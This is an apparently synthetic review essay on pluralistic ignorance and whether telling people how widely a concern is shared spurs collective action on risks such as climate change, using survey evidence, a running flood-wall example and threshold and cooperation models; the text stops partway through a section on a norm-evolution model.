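# Pluralistic ignorance and the use of social norm information to encourage collective action on public risks

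## What pluralistic ignorance is and what norm information is meant to do

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think or feel. Suppose an engineer tells a public meeting that the town's old flood wall has cracks and asks for questions. Most of the people in the hall are worried, but nobody wants to be the one who panics, so they all sit still and look round to see how the others have taken the news. Seeing everyone else sitting still, they go home thinking that their neighbours are calm. Nobody starts a petition, and the wall isn't repaired.

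Researchers have used the idea to explain student drinking, racial exclusion and tax avoidance, and more recently inaction on climate change and Covid-19. It appeals to anyone who wants collective action on a public risk. If the townspeople are already worried, and hold back only because they underestimate how worried the others are, nobody has to change their minds about the wall. It might be enough to tell them, truthfully, how many of them are worried.

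### An exact definition

Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, describes pluralistic ignorance as a situation in which group members "systematically misestimate" their peers' attitudes, feelings and private behaviour. Misestimates are systematic when most members err in the same direction, so that their errors do not cancel out. A town is therefore in pluralistic ignorance if most residents wrongly think that nobody else cares, but not if only one does. Researchers detect it by comparing the average of what people report about themselves with the average of what they guess about the typical member. Social psychology students at Reed College in Oregon have run such surveys on their own campus for years, and Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* lists the averages for each question.

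People easily confuse pluralistic ignorance with the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others are more like oneself than they are. Miller points out that false consensus is a correlation between people's own positions and their guesses about others, while pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the average guess and the truth. A group can therefore show both, although they sound like opposites. Suppose that seven of ten residents are worried about the wall. The worried residents each guess that five are worried, and the three calm residents each guess two. The average guess is 4.1 against a true figure of 7, which is pluralistic ignorance. The worried residents also guess higher than the calm ones, which is false consensus.

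False uniqueness is harder to separate from pluralistic ignorance because authors use the term in different ways. Larimer and Neighbors (2003) apply it to anyone who wrongly concludes that their attitudes or behaviour are unlike other people's. By that definition, each worried resident who thinks they are alone in worrying shows false uniqueness, and the town has pluralistic ignorance because so many residents do. Miller notes that the term more often means seeing oneself as better than average, for example at driving, which need not involve any particular group.

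Plain ignorance is simpler. If a resident has never heard about the cracks in the wall, a leaflet from the engineer would tell them. Residents in pluralistic ignorance may know all about the cracks, but they are confident in a mistaken belief about where the town stands.

### The terms

Studies in this field keep what people think apart from what they think others think. The flood wall gives an example of each term.

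| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order opinion | What a person thinks or feels about the issue itself | "The wall worries me." |
| Second-order belief | What a person believes others think or feel about the issue | "About four in ten people here are worried." |
| Perception gap | The share of people who actually hold a view minus the share that people estimate hold it | 70% are worried and the average guess is 40%, a gap of 30 points |
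| Descriptive norm | What most people in a group do | Most households keep sandbags |
| Injunctive norm | What most people in a group approve of or think should be done | Most residents think the town should repair the wall |
| Norm information | A true statement about how many people hold a view or do something, which someone gives in order to correct a second-order belief | "Seven in ten residents are worried about the wall." |
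| Norm feedback | Norm information together with the recipient's own position | "You have 5 sandbags. The average on your street is 20." |
| Reference group | The people whose views or conduct the message describes | The town in one message, the street in the other |

A positive perception gap means that people underestimate how widely a view is held, and a negative gap means that they overestimate it. The example of norm information in the table reports only a worry, so a resident who reads it still does not know whether the neighbours are doing anything about the wall or would approve of someone who did.

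Norm feedback can correct a person in two ways at once. *Cognitive-Affective Change Mechanisms in Personalized Normative Feedback* explains that, in the form that campaigns against student drinking use, a heavy drinker learns both that other students drink less than he does and that they drink less than he thinks. If he then cuts down, either piece of information could be the reason.

### From Allport to Princeton

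The psychologist Floyd Allport wrote in 1924 of an "illusion of universality of opinions". The term "pluralistic ignorance" followed in a 1931 book that he wrote with his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed American college students and found that most white fraternity members said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. According to Miller, other answers in the survey explained the votes by showing that the members who favoured admission wrongly believed they were in the minority.

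Another early case is Richard Schanck's study of a small community he called Elm Hollow, retold in *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999). An outspoken church leader, "Mrs. Salt", held strict views that people rarely challenged in public. In interviews, church members told Schanck that the other members were much closer to her views than they themselves were. Katz and Schanck later described the general pattern as "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes".

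Psychologists then mostly left the subject alone until Bibb Latané and John Darley studied why bystanders fail to help. In their best-known experiment, people filled in questionnaires, alone or in groups of three, while smoke drifted into the room. According to the online psychology textbook of CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75% of the people working alone had reported the smoke within four minutes, but someone had done so in only 12% of the groups. In five of the eight groups nobody ever reported it, even when smoke filled the room. If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, at least one of them would do so about 98% of the time. The groups also took longer to notice the smoke, over 20 seconds compared with about 5 for people working alone, but that delay hardly explains why they went minutes without reporting it.

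Latané and Darley thought that each person hid their alarm and took the others' composure as real. FORRT's *Bystander Effect* sets out another of their explanations, diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else will act. The reporting rates cannot distinguish between the two. The result also does not hold for every emergency. The podcast Skeptoid discusses video of real public conflicts in three places, where somebody stepped in about 90% of the time. But a fight is easier to recognize as an emergency than smoke from a vent, and misreading other people's calm should matter most when the event is unclear.

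Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland tested the belief more directly. According to Wardwell, they gave students an almost incomprehensible paper and invited them to come to the experimenter if they had serious trouble with it. On average, the students guessed that 37% of the others would ask for help, but none did. In a follow-up, students read the paper in groups, and only some groups were told they could ask for help. Again nobody asked, but students who had been told they could ask rated their own understanding lower relative to the rest of their group than students who had not. Another person's silence is evidence of understanding only if that person was free to ask. The students seem to have attributed their own silence to embarrassment and everyone else's to understanding.

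Most later work builds on Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's 1993 study of drinking at Princeton University. They asked undergraduates to rate, on an 11-point scale, how comfortable they felt with students' drinking habits there and how comfortable the average student felt. If the sample resembles the student body, the two averages should match, since students cannot all be less comfortable than the average student. But students rated their own comfort well below the average student's. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another. This first survey had 132 participants, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a project that rebuilds classic studies to test AI simulations of participants. The difference remained in a second survey of 242 participants, which varied the order of the questions and also asked about friends.

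An older survey by Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz shows how large such an error can be. Fewer than 20% of the students chose either of the two most permissive statements about drinking as their own view, but more than 60% chose one of them as the general attitude on campus. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), who report these figures in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, stress that the error in both surveys concerns the injunctive norm (what students approve of) rather than how much they drink.

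To study the consequences, Prentice and Miller then questioned second-year students in September and again in December. The women's attitudes did not move towards the norm they wrongly believed existed, but the men's did, so a false norm can become a true one. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, found a more extreme version of this in a computer model where everyone in a group starts out silent and each agent in turn either shows its real inclination or copies the others. When copying is too common, hardly anyone breaks the silence, and eventually nobody wants to speak any more. A simulation can only show that this is possible, but it suggests that hidden concern may not last indefinitely.

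The last of the Princeton studies, with 94 students, is the closest to collective action. The university had just banned beer kegs. Students believed that the average student disliked the ban more than they did, and those who felt out of step in this way offered to collect fewer signatures and spend fewer hours on a protest. The finding is a correlation, but feeling different from other students went with doing less even though these students overestimated how much others opposed the ban. The people behind the flood wall make the opposite error, so the keg study is weaker support for telling them the true figure than it first appears.

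### The chain that norm information relies on

For a statement such as "seven in ten residents are worried" to get the wall repaired, five things have to hold.

1. Many people are concerned about the risk.
2. People underestimate how many others are concerned.
3. A message corrects the estimate.
4. The new estimate raises willingness to act.
5. Willingness becomes action.

Katz and Schanck believed they had seen the whole chain work in the 1930s. Supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, had tried to stop straw polls on it. Once polls showed the state of opinion, the ban collapsed "like a punctured balloon", in the passage Miller quotes. Repeal also had other causes, including the Depression.

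Any of these links can fail while the others hold. If few people are worried, those few will learn from the true figure that they really are alone. If people already guess correctly, there is nothing to correct. Miller notes that people in the aggregate are very good at estimating how common beliefs and actions are; pluralistic ignorance is an exception. People can also overestimate support for a cause. Students at Vassar College in the early 1970s thought their peers were more liberal than they actually were, so an accurate figure would have discouraged support for a liberal cause.

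People also weigh a message against their own experience. The residents saw a silent hall, so to accept the percentage in a leaflet, they have to believe that the silence misled them. Miller writes that even when people revise their estimates, they rarely move all the way to the true figure.

Whether a new estimate of others' views makes people readier to act depends on what was holding them back. If they feared looking like suckers for helping to pay for a wall when others did not, news of shared concern may help, since many people are conditional cooperators who contribute more when they believe that others will. Fear of disapproval is harder to overcome, because a resident may learn that most neighbours agree with her and still dread the one who will call her hysterical. Schroeder and Prentice suggest two ways a correction could change social pressure. People may come to think that the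 group expects something different of them, or that its members are less united in what they expect, which makes the expectation easier to ignore. Drawing on older research on conformity, they argue that even one dissenter sharply weakens a group's influence on its members.

People who are willing to act can also fail to do so. Miller describes an experiment by Chernoff and Davison, who corrected students' beliefs about their peers' risky sexual behaviour. Over the next six months, women reported fewer partners and men reported more condom use. Neither group reported more conversations with partners about safe sex, although the students had set themselves that goal as well. Action on a public risk tends to be more like those conversations than like using a condom, because someone has to approach other people and raise an uncomfortable subject.

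Modest losses at each link add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the town has 1,000 adults and a perception gap of 30 points, and a message closes half the gap. If every 10 points of correction make another 2% of adults willing to sign a petition, the message makes 30 more people willing, and a third of them sign. A researcher who measured only people's estimates of others' concern would report a large effect, even though the petition gained just ten names. Surveys can settle the first two links, but the other three need experiments, so it makes sense to review the evidence in the order of the chain, starting with how badly people misjudge one another's concern.

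## How far people misjudge others' concern, and why

The largest measurement comes from the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, which covered 129,902 people in 125 countries. Interviewers asked each person whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 other people in the same country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% said yes and the average guess was 43%, a perception gap of 26 points. About four in five people guessed too low for their own country, and the average guess was below the true figure in all 125 countries.

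Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, reused these data to test whether AI models could reproduce people's guesses. They calculated an average gap of 28.7 points, without weighting countries by population. The gap was about 12 points in Thailand, 13 in France and 44 in Guinea.

In the same poll, 89% of respondents wanted their government to do more about global warming. The interviewers didn't ask people to guess that share, so the poll doesn't show how far people misjudge it, and the 26-point gap applies to willingness to pay.

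### Climate policy and future generations

Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, covered more kinds of opinion in a single country. They asked 6,119 American adults what percentage of Americans were at least somewhat worried about climate change, and what percentage supported each of four policies. They then compared the guesses with polls that Yale's climate communication programme published the same year. Four of the five results follow.

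| Opinion | Actual share | Average guess | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% | 23 points |
| Supports a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with other taxes cut by the same amount | 67% | 37% | 30 points |
| Supports solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% | 37 points |
| Supports a Green New Deal, a programme of clean energy and jobs | 66% | 38% | 28 points |

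Depending on the item, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low. Education made little difference. People with a doctorate were off by 27 points on average, and people who had left school without a diploma were off by 28. Respondents' guesses about their own state were as inaccurate as their guesses about the whole country, although they presumably meet more people from their own state than from elsewhere in the country.

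Poll questions can describe a policy too favorably. The description of the Green New Deal, for instance, listed jobs and a stronger economy as benefits but left out the cost. Sparkman and colleagues showed their respondents the same descriptions the pollsters had used, so they argue that any favorable wording should have raised respondents' guesses about public support as well as the support itself. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone can guess what Americans think of the Green New Deal in general without allowing for how a favorable description sways the people who answer the poll.

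People underestimate others' concern for future generations as well as for the climate. Law, Young and Syropoulos, in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked 499 Americans how many generations ahead people should have in mind when they make collective decisions, and asked 499 others to guess the average answer. The average answer was 17 generations and the average guess was 13. For decisions by elected officials, the figures were 16 and 13. They also measured how far ahead people feel any moral concern, which came to 28 generations, or about 700 years, against a guess of 21.

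These gaps are much smaller than the climate gaps relative to the spread of answers, and part of each may not be a misjudgement. Answers could run from 0 to 50 generations and varied widely. For the two questions on decisions, the standard deviation was about as large as the average. With answers this spread out, a minority who answer 50 can pull the average well above what a typical person says, so a respondent who correctly pictured a typical American could still have guessed below the average.

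### Politicians and their advisers

Staff members of the US Congress also underestimated public support for regulating carbon pollution in an August 2016 survey, even though politicians have more reason than most people to know what voters think. The survey covered 106 staffers, mostly chiefs of staff and policy advisers. Those who favoured regulation gave higher estimates of public support than those who opposed it, but both groups guessed too low.

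German politicians also underestimate how willing the public is to accept climate measures, according to Leuphana University of Lüneburg's *Climate Protection* (2025), which describes a study by Timur Sevincer and Wilhelm Hofmann. The 1,599 politicians who replied were most mistaken about taxes and regulation for products that damage the climate, the measures that could achieve the most. Politicians of all parties made this error, and it was larger than the error German citizens made about each other. A politician who wrongly thinks a carbon tax is unpopular has a reason not to propose it, whatever voters believe about their neighbours. For the same reason, the mayor of the town with the cracked flood wall may need the true figure more than the residents do.

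The survey of congressional staff was one of six that the same researchers ran between 2014 and 2016, mostly of the American and Chinese publics. People in both countries underestimated how many of their fellow citizens accepted that global warming was happening, and those who rejected it themselves gave the lowest estimates. Americans and Chinese also underestimated acceptance in each other's country.

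The researchers then tried to correct one of these beliefs by telling a random part of an American sample that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. Support for a climate agreement between the two countries rose by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 10, a small increase for such a surprising statistic. Part of the increase seemed to occur because respondents now thought that the Chinese themselves expected China to keep its promises. The experiment also concerned a foreign partner in a deal, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if people learned the truth about their own neighbours.

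### Why the guesses are too low

People misjudge others' concern partly because worried people keep quiet. In the 1970s the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence", in which people who fear isolation stop voicing an opinion once they think they are in the minority. Others who share the opinion then hear it less often, think it is rarer than it is, and fall silent too.

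Suppose 700 of the 1,000 adults in the flood wall town are worried and 300 are calm. If all the calm residents speak their minds but only a quarter of the worried ones do, a listener around town will hear from 175 worried people and 300 calm ones. Even if the listener counts correctly, they will conclude that 37% of the town is worried.

According to Sparkman and colleagues' summary of a 2016 study by Nathan Geiger and Janet Swim, students underestimated how concerned their peers were about climate change, and such underestimates make people less willing to discuss it. When people stay silent, others also underestimate how concerned their peers are.

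People also read public behaviour as private belief, like the students who took their classmates' silence over an incomprehensible paper for understanding. On climate change, most of what people see is inaction. Neighbours drive to work and governments miss their targets, so it is natural to infer that others don't care much. Sparkman and colleagues connect this with an older finding that people's impressions of public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion, especially when opinion has changed but the law has not. If visible action corrects this impression, people who live among more protesters should guess better, and they do, slightly. After adjustment for personal politics and other differences, residents of the states with the most environmental protests per head were off by 25.9 points, compared with 28.3 in the states with the fewest.

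Another cause is social projection, the habit of using one's own view as a guide to everyone else's. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of what people understand by common words, participants tended to expect about two-thirds of other people to share their answer, almost regardless of how many did. Some whose answer almost nobody shared still thought they were in the majority. Projection also appears in the climate data. Very liberal Americans underestimated concern and support by 22 points on average, and very conservative ones by 33.

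But projection cannot explain why the average guess is too low. If everyone in the flood wall town projected completely, the 700 worried residents would guess that 100% are worried, and the 300 calm ones would guess 0%. The average guess would be 70%, which is exactly right. Projection spreads the guesses apart without changing their average, so something else must lower it. Powdthavee and Geiger see both effects across countries. Guesses are higher where more people are willing to pay, but they are well below the true figures almost everywhere. The pattern is so regular that the best AI model in their tests predicted a country's average guess to within about five points.

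Loud minorities plausibly contribute to that downward pull, because people notice and remember what is rare. *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026) describes experiments in which participants saw a series of faces, 45% of them Black, and estimated on average that more than half had been Black. When a quarter of the faces belonged to one group, participants overestimated that group more if it was Black than if it was White. These experiments tested memory for faces, not for opinions on the climate, but someone who openly denies climate change is probably at least as memorable as a face.

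The Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* describes a conference where the psychologist Sandra Geiger may have seen the result. The speaker asked the audience what percentage of people were sceptical of climate change. Some said 30% and others 50%, but the figure was about 5%.

News coverage can make a minority even more prominent. Sparkman and colleagues note that American media have historically given climate change deniers too much time alongside scientists, and have presented conservatives as opposed to climate policy when they are divided. People who regularly followed Fox News and other conservative outlets guessed lower than people who did not, but so did readers of small left-wing publications. The audience of every kind of outlet was off by roughly 25 to 30 points, so choice of news source accounts for little of the error.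 It may cause even less, since people choose news that suits views they already have.

### How much of the gap is ordinary guesswork

All these explanations assume that people have a false picture of one another. But someone with a perfectly accurate picture might still write down a wrong number. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to hedge towards the middle of the scale, whatever the subject. In the simplest version,

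estimate = 50 + w × (actual − 50)

where w is the weight that people give to what they know. If w is 1, they report what they know, and if w is 0, they always answer 50. With w = 0.5, a true 70% becomes 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A researcher would record a perception gap of ten points in a town where everyone knew perfectly well how the others felt.

Marghetis, Guay and colleagues (2018), in *The psychophysics of society*, tested a more refined version of this idea by asking 400 Americans, recruited online, to estimate the size of 24 groups. Some were politically sensitive, such as Muslims, but others were groups that hardly anyone has a motive to misjudge, such as people living east of the Mississippi River. On average, respondents overestimated all 14 groups that made up less than half the population and underestimated all ten that made up more. People who knew less about politics or were worse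 with numbers hedged more, as one would expect if hedging comes from uncertainty.

In their model, people think in odds instead of percentages, so that a share of 75% is 3 to 1. They then mix what they know with the share that they regard as typical:

log odds of estimate = w × log odds of actual share + (1 − w) × log odds of typical share

If w is 0.5 and the typical share is 50%, a true 70% becomes 60.4%, so the simple formula works nearly as well for ordinary majorities. This formula is useful because it also allows typical shares other than 50%.

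Hedging towards 50% could produce many of the milder gaps in the literature, but it cannot produce an average guess below 50% for a true majority. As long as w is not negative, the simple formula gives at least 50 for any true share above 50. Even people who ignored the question and picked numbers at random between 0 and 100 would average about 50. To turn the worldwide 69% into 43%, w would have to be −0.37, which would mean that people guess lower where true support is higher, but across countries they guess higher. Kardosh and Sklar make a similar point about the faces in their research, since hedging towards the size of a typical minority cannot raise an estimate of 45% above 50%.

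People may hedge towards a figure lower than 50%, which weakens this argument. In the survey by Marghetis and colleagues, 63% of American adults owned their homes, but the average guess was 44%. About 56% lived east of the Mississippi, and the average guess was also 44%. People don't hide that they live east of the Mississippi for fear of disapproval, so an average guess below 50% does not by itself prove that people have misread each other.

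The model's predictions for the 24 groups imply that respondents gave about half weight to what they knew and hedged their answers towards roughly 41%. That would turn a true 66% into about 54%, and a true 80% into about 63%. The people whom Sparkman and colleagues surveyed guessed that 43% of Americans were worried about climate change, 38% supported the Green New Deal, and 43% supported renewable power on public land. For the items in the table above, their guesses were 11 to 19 points lower than hedging predicts. By comparison, the model's largest error for any of the 24 groups was 9 points, for home owners.

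The same calculation reduces the worldwide figure from 69% to about 56%. Hedging would then account for roughly half of the 26-point gap, and misreading of other people for the rest. This division is rough because it assumes that people in 125 countries hedge the way 400 Americans did. But a campaigner who treats the whole gap as false belief is probably overestimating how much misperception there is to correct.

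Other evidence also suggests that hedging does not fully explain the misjudgement. On the scale from 0 to 50 generations that Law and colleagues used, people's guesses about collective decisions averaged 13, below the true average of 17. Hedging towards the midpoint would have raised the guesses above 17. Some surveys avoid percentages. In Behavioral Scientist's *We Still Underestimate Others’ Support for Climate Action*, nearly 6 in 10 Americans thought that people should install solar panels on their homes, but only 3 in 10 of those who thought so believed that most others agreed. Respondents did not have to give a number, so they could not hedge towards the middle of a scale. However, a majority of just under 60% is easy to mistake for a minority, and the question does not show by how much people misjudged the level of support.

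### Where people guess too high

If people hedge their estimates, they should overestimate how common rare things are. Kevin Tiede of the University of Erfurt and his colleagues tested this in five surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States.

Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, describes a survey in which researchers asked participants whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do it. Thirty-seven percent said they would, and 4% did. On average, participants guessed that 34% of the others had said yes and that 23% had donated.

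So they guessed almost correctly how many people said they were willing, but greatly overestimated how many followed through. Their guesses imply that about two in three willing people did so, when the real figure was closer to one in nine. In another of the surveys, participants overestimated how many people supported unpopular policies or had uncommon habits, and underestimated the numbers for popular policies and common habits. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* quotes Tiede as saying that general habits of estimation could explain part of what researchers have called pluralistic ignorance. They could not explain all of it, because a tendency to guess closer to 50% fits the guesses about donors but would have pushed the guesses about willingness above the actual 37%, and those were slightly below it.

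How far people misjudge others' opinions also depends on how the opinion is worded. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) found that people in four of 11 countries overestimated how many of their compatriots think climate change is mainly caused by humans. In China, the overestimate was 17 points. However, people in all 11 countries also overestimated the number of sceptics.

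Party affects these guesses less than one might expect. In the survey by Sparkman and colleagues, Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but Democrats also guessed that support for every item was below 50%. Americans' guesses about the whole country were close to actual support among Republicans alone, and were even lower for the carbon tax and for renewable power on public land.

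In the American surveys of 2014 to 2016, however, Republicans who accepted climate change overestimated how many others in their party did. These Republicans would find the national figure encouraging but might find their own party's figure disappointing. A perception gap therefore depends on the opinion and the reference group, so a campaigner who has measured one gap cannot assume that the next will be in the same direction.

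### Whether people mean what they tell pollsters

If people exaggerate their concern in surveys, the true share of concerned people is lower than the measured share, and some of those who seem to underestimate it are right.

Willingness to pay is the most doubtful case of misjudgment. When Gallup asked people around the world whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, 69% said yes. When Tiede and colleagues asked about giving it to the charity WWF, 37% did. The gap between the actual share and the average guess was 26 points in the Gallup poll but only 3 in the later survey, mainly because fewer people said yes; the average guess was lower too. The two surveys covered different countries, and some people may have refused because they dislike WWF. But the comparison suggests that people agree more readily to a vague request than to a specific one, and that they may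 allow for this when they guess about others.

Milligan reports that in two further experiments, Tiede and colleagues told some participants that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their income. Those participants said they were more willing to donate, but the information had no obvious effect on what they gave.

Still, people's answers are related to how they act. When researchers gave people in an American sample money to divide, those who had said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than those who had said they would not. This does not show that 69% of people would really pay every month.

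According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, researchers also guard against polite answers by hiding the climate questions among others, so that respondents cannot work out the "right" answer, or by telling respondents that the government will see what they say. One of these researchers, Fabre, told the outlet that polls are rarely wrong by more than 5%. Most of the American gaps are too large for an error of that size to explain. But his figure does not apply to the 33-point gap between the share of people who promised a donation and the share who made one.

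In a different defence, Law and colleagues argue that people who report more concern for future generations than they attribute to others are unlikely to be faking it to fit in, because by their own estimate they would fit in better by reporting less concern. This is a good argument against conformity as an explanation, but people can also exaggerate to impress a researcher or to think well of themselves.

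Worry is a clearer measure of concern than willingness to pay, because a person who is worried about the climate may still give nothing to WWF if they have other uses for the money or doubt that the donation would help.

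## How beliefs about others change a person's own choice

Suppose a resident of the flood wall town reads in a leaflet that seven in ten of her neighbours are worried, and she believes it. The wall is no more dangerous than it was before she read the leaflet. If she was already worried and did nothing, the leaflet has to change some other part of her decision, and the change may not be the one the campaigners want. She might sign a petition because so many people agree with her, or she might decide that with 700 worried people in town, someone else will deal with the problem.

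### Reasons to join in

Other people's worry is evidence about the danger. For example, some neighbours may live beside the flood wall and have seen water coming through it. But if all 700 neighbours are worried because they heard the same engineer, their worry adds little to what the engineer said.

Knowing how many people in her town are worried about a risk also helps a person predict how they will treat her. If most of them are worried, they are less likely to think her hysterical for raising the subject. And a petition seems more likely to succeed in a town where 700 people might sign it.

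Fairness is a further reason, and economists have measured it in the laboratory. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, looked for conditional cooperators, who give more if others do, among 44 students in Zurich. Each student belonged to a group of four and had 20 tokens, worth real money, to keep or to put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group:

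payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but leaves its owner 0.6 tokens worse off. Each student ends up with 20 tokens if everyone keeps theirs and 32 if everyone contributes everything. But a student who cares only about money should contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

The researchers gave each student a table listing every average amount that the other three group members might contribute, from 0 to 20 tokens, and asked how much the student would give in each case. Students also chose a single contribution without knowing what the others would do. A die roll then selected one student in each group whose table would count, and the other three paid in their single contributions. Any line of the table could cost real money, so students had a reason to answer honestly. They played only once, so nobody could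 gain by building a reputation for generosity.

Half of the 44 students gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 wrote zero on every line. Six roughly matched the others up to about ten tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more, like the resident who thinks somebody else will act. The last three fitted none of these patterns.

Even the conditional cooperators favoured themselves. Only four matched the others exactly, and only 12% of the entries in their tables were higher than the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why contributions usually decline when groups play such games repeatedly. Suppose two-thirds of a group give 80% of what they expect the others to give, and one-third give nothing. If they first expect an average of 10 tokens, the actual average is 5.3. If they then expect 5.3, the next average is 2.8. Telling people that others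 contribute a lot therefore raises contributions only as long as the others actually do.

The students' tables also concerned what others gave, while the leaflet reports only that others are worried. A conditional cooperator who learns that 700 people are worried, and then sees ten names on the petition, may conclude that 690 of them are leaving the work to others.

### The choice as an inequality

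These reasons, and the reason for leaving it to others, fit into one rule. A person acts if

(change in the chance of success × benefit) + social reward > cost

The first term contains the difference that one more person makes to the chance of success. That difference can be tiny even when success is very likely.

Take a street of 11 households where the council will repair a drain if at least five of them sign a petition. One household's signature matters only if exactly four of the other ten sign. If the resident thinks that each of the others will sign with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance that her signature decides the matter is

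210 × q⁴ × (1 − q)⁶

where 210 is the number of ways to pick four households out of ten. With q at 10%, the chance is about 1%. At 40% it is 25%, and at 70% it is below 4%.

If the repair is worth 100 to her, she values the time and trouble of signing at 10, and she gets no social reward, then her expected benefit from signing is about 1 when she expects few others to sign, 25 when she expects a moderate number, and 4 when she expects many. She signs only in the middle case, where the benefit exceeds 10. A message that raises her estimate of how many others will sign from 10% to 40% therefore leads her to sign, while one that raises it from 40% to 70% leads her not to.

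Economists call actions strategic complements if other people's participation makes one's own more worthwhile, and strategic substitutes if it makes one's own less necessary. On this street, signing is a complement while the petition looks likely to fall short and a substitute once it looks likely to succeed. Even when her signature seems less necessary, the social reward can be enough to make her sign. If 70% of the neighbours sign and their approval is worth 7 to her, signing is worth about 11, so she signs.

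A higher estimate of others' support can affect every part of the inequality.

| Part of the inequality | How a higher estimate can encourage action | How it can discourage action |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of success | The effort no longer looks hopeless | Enough others will act anyway |
| Benefit | So many worried people suggest a real danger | No obvious way |
| Social reward | More people will approve | Joining in is no longer a distinction |
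| Cost | Less risk of standing alone or being the only one who pays | A large protest may provoke the police |

In a large population, the first term is close to zero because one more person makes no noticeable difference to a march of 100,000 or 120,000. People who march must do so mainly for the social reward or because they would feel bad about staying at home, so a new estimate of the crowd's size has to affect their choice through those motives.

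### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of crowds in 1978 that replaces this calculation with one number per person. The number is the person's threshold, the share of others who must take part before that person joins.

Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks*, describe a standard game in which thresholds arise naturally. Everyone chooses between an old and a new action, and wants to do the same as their neighbours. A person earns 1 for each neighbour with whom they share the old action, and 1 + a for each with whom they share the new one. If a share s of the neighbours have switched, switching pays (1 + a) × s and staying pays 1 − s, so a person switches once

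s ≥ 1 / (2 + a)

If neither action is better, a is 0 and the threshold is half. If sharing the new action is worth twice as much, a is 1 and the threshold falls to a third.

Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 adults in the flood wall town are worried, and each of the 700 will sign a petition only if they believe that at least half the town is worried. Nobody signs if they all guess 43%, the worldwide average guess in the Gallup poll, but all 700 sign if they learn that the true figure is 70%. They don't have to believe the leaflet completely, since any estimate of 50% or more is enough.

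This result depends on everyone having the same threshold. If the worried residents' thresholds were instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 43% of the 700 would already be willing to sign at an estimate of 43%.

| Thresholds of the 700 worried residents | Sign at an estimate of 43% | Sign at 56.5% (half the gap closed) | Sign at 70% (the true figure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 0 | 700 | 700 |
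| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 301 | 396 | 490 |

With spread thresholds, the true figure adds 189 signatures instead of 700. If the leaflet closes only half the gap, it adds about 95.

The effect may also wear off if residents care more about how many people are acting than about how many are worried. Suppose the action is a weekly protest outside the town hall. A hundred of the worried residents will go whatever happens. Each of the other 600 will go only if they expect at least a certain share of the town to protest, and these minimum shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If they take the leaflet to mean that 70% of the town will come, 520 people turn up the first week. They see that this is only 52% of the town, so 412 come the next week and 347 the week after, and attendance eventually settles at 250. Without the leaflet, a town that expected 43% would have started with 358 protesters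 and also settled at 250.

Attendance stays up if people have similar thresholds for joining. Suppose all 700 will protest as long as at least half the town does. After reading the leaflet, they come the first week, see 70% of the town there and keep coming. Without it, they would all have stayed at home, week after week. But each person must also expect the others to have read the leaflet, or she will still expect an empty square. A single message can therefore have a lasting effect in a town where silence and protest are both stable, but it does little where only one of them is.

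### When beliefs lag behind opinions

In Granovetter's model, private opinions never change. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built one in which people's opinions, their actions and their beliefs about others all change together. The people in it choose between an old norm and a new one. Each person has three variables:

- an action, x, which is 1 for supporting the new norm, −1 for supporting the old one and 0 for staying silent
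- an attitude, y, from −1 (strongly for the old norm) to 1 (strongly for the new one)
- a belief about the average attitude, z, on the same scale

In each round, everyone picks the action with the highest payoff:

payoff = b·x − c·|x| + k₁·y·x + k₂·z·x

Here b is the benefit of the new norm, c is what a person loses by taking a side, k₁ is the weight people give to their own attitude (y), and k₂ is the weight they give to what they think others want (z). Staying silent has a value of 0, so a person supports the new norm if b + k₁y + k₂z is greater than c.

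A resident might want the wall repaired (y = 0.6) but think the town leans slightly against it (z = −0.2). With b and c both set to 0.2, as in many of the simulations, the two cancel out. If she gives her own attitude and the town's a weight of 0.5 each, the remaining terms add up to 0.2, and she speaks up. If she gives her own attitude a weight of 0.2 and the town's a weight of 0.8, they add up to −0.04, and she keeps quiet.

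After acting, people see the average action of those who took a side, so silent people don't count. In the earlier example, 175 worried residents and 300 calm ones spoke honestly. The visible average is therefore −0.26, although it would be +0.4 if everyone spoke honestly.

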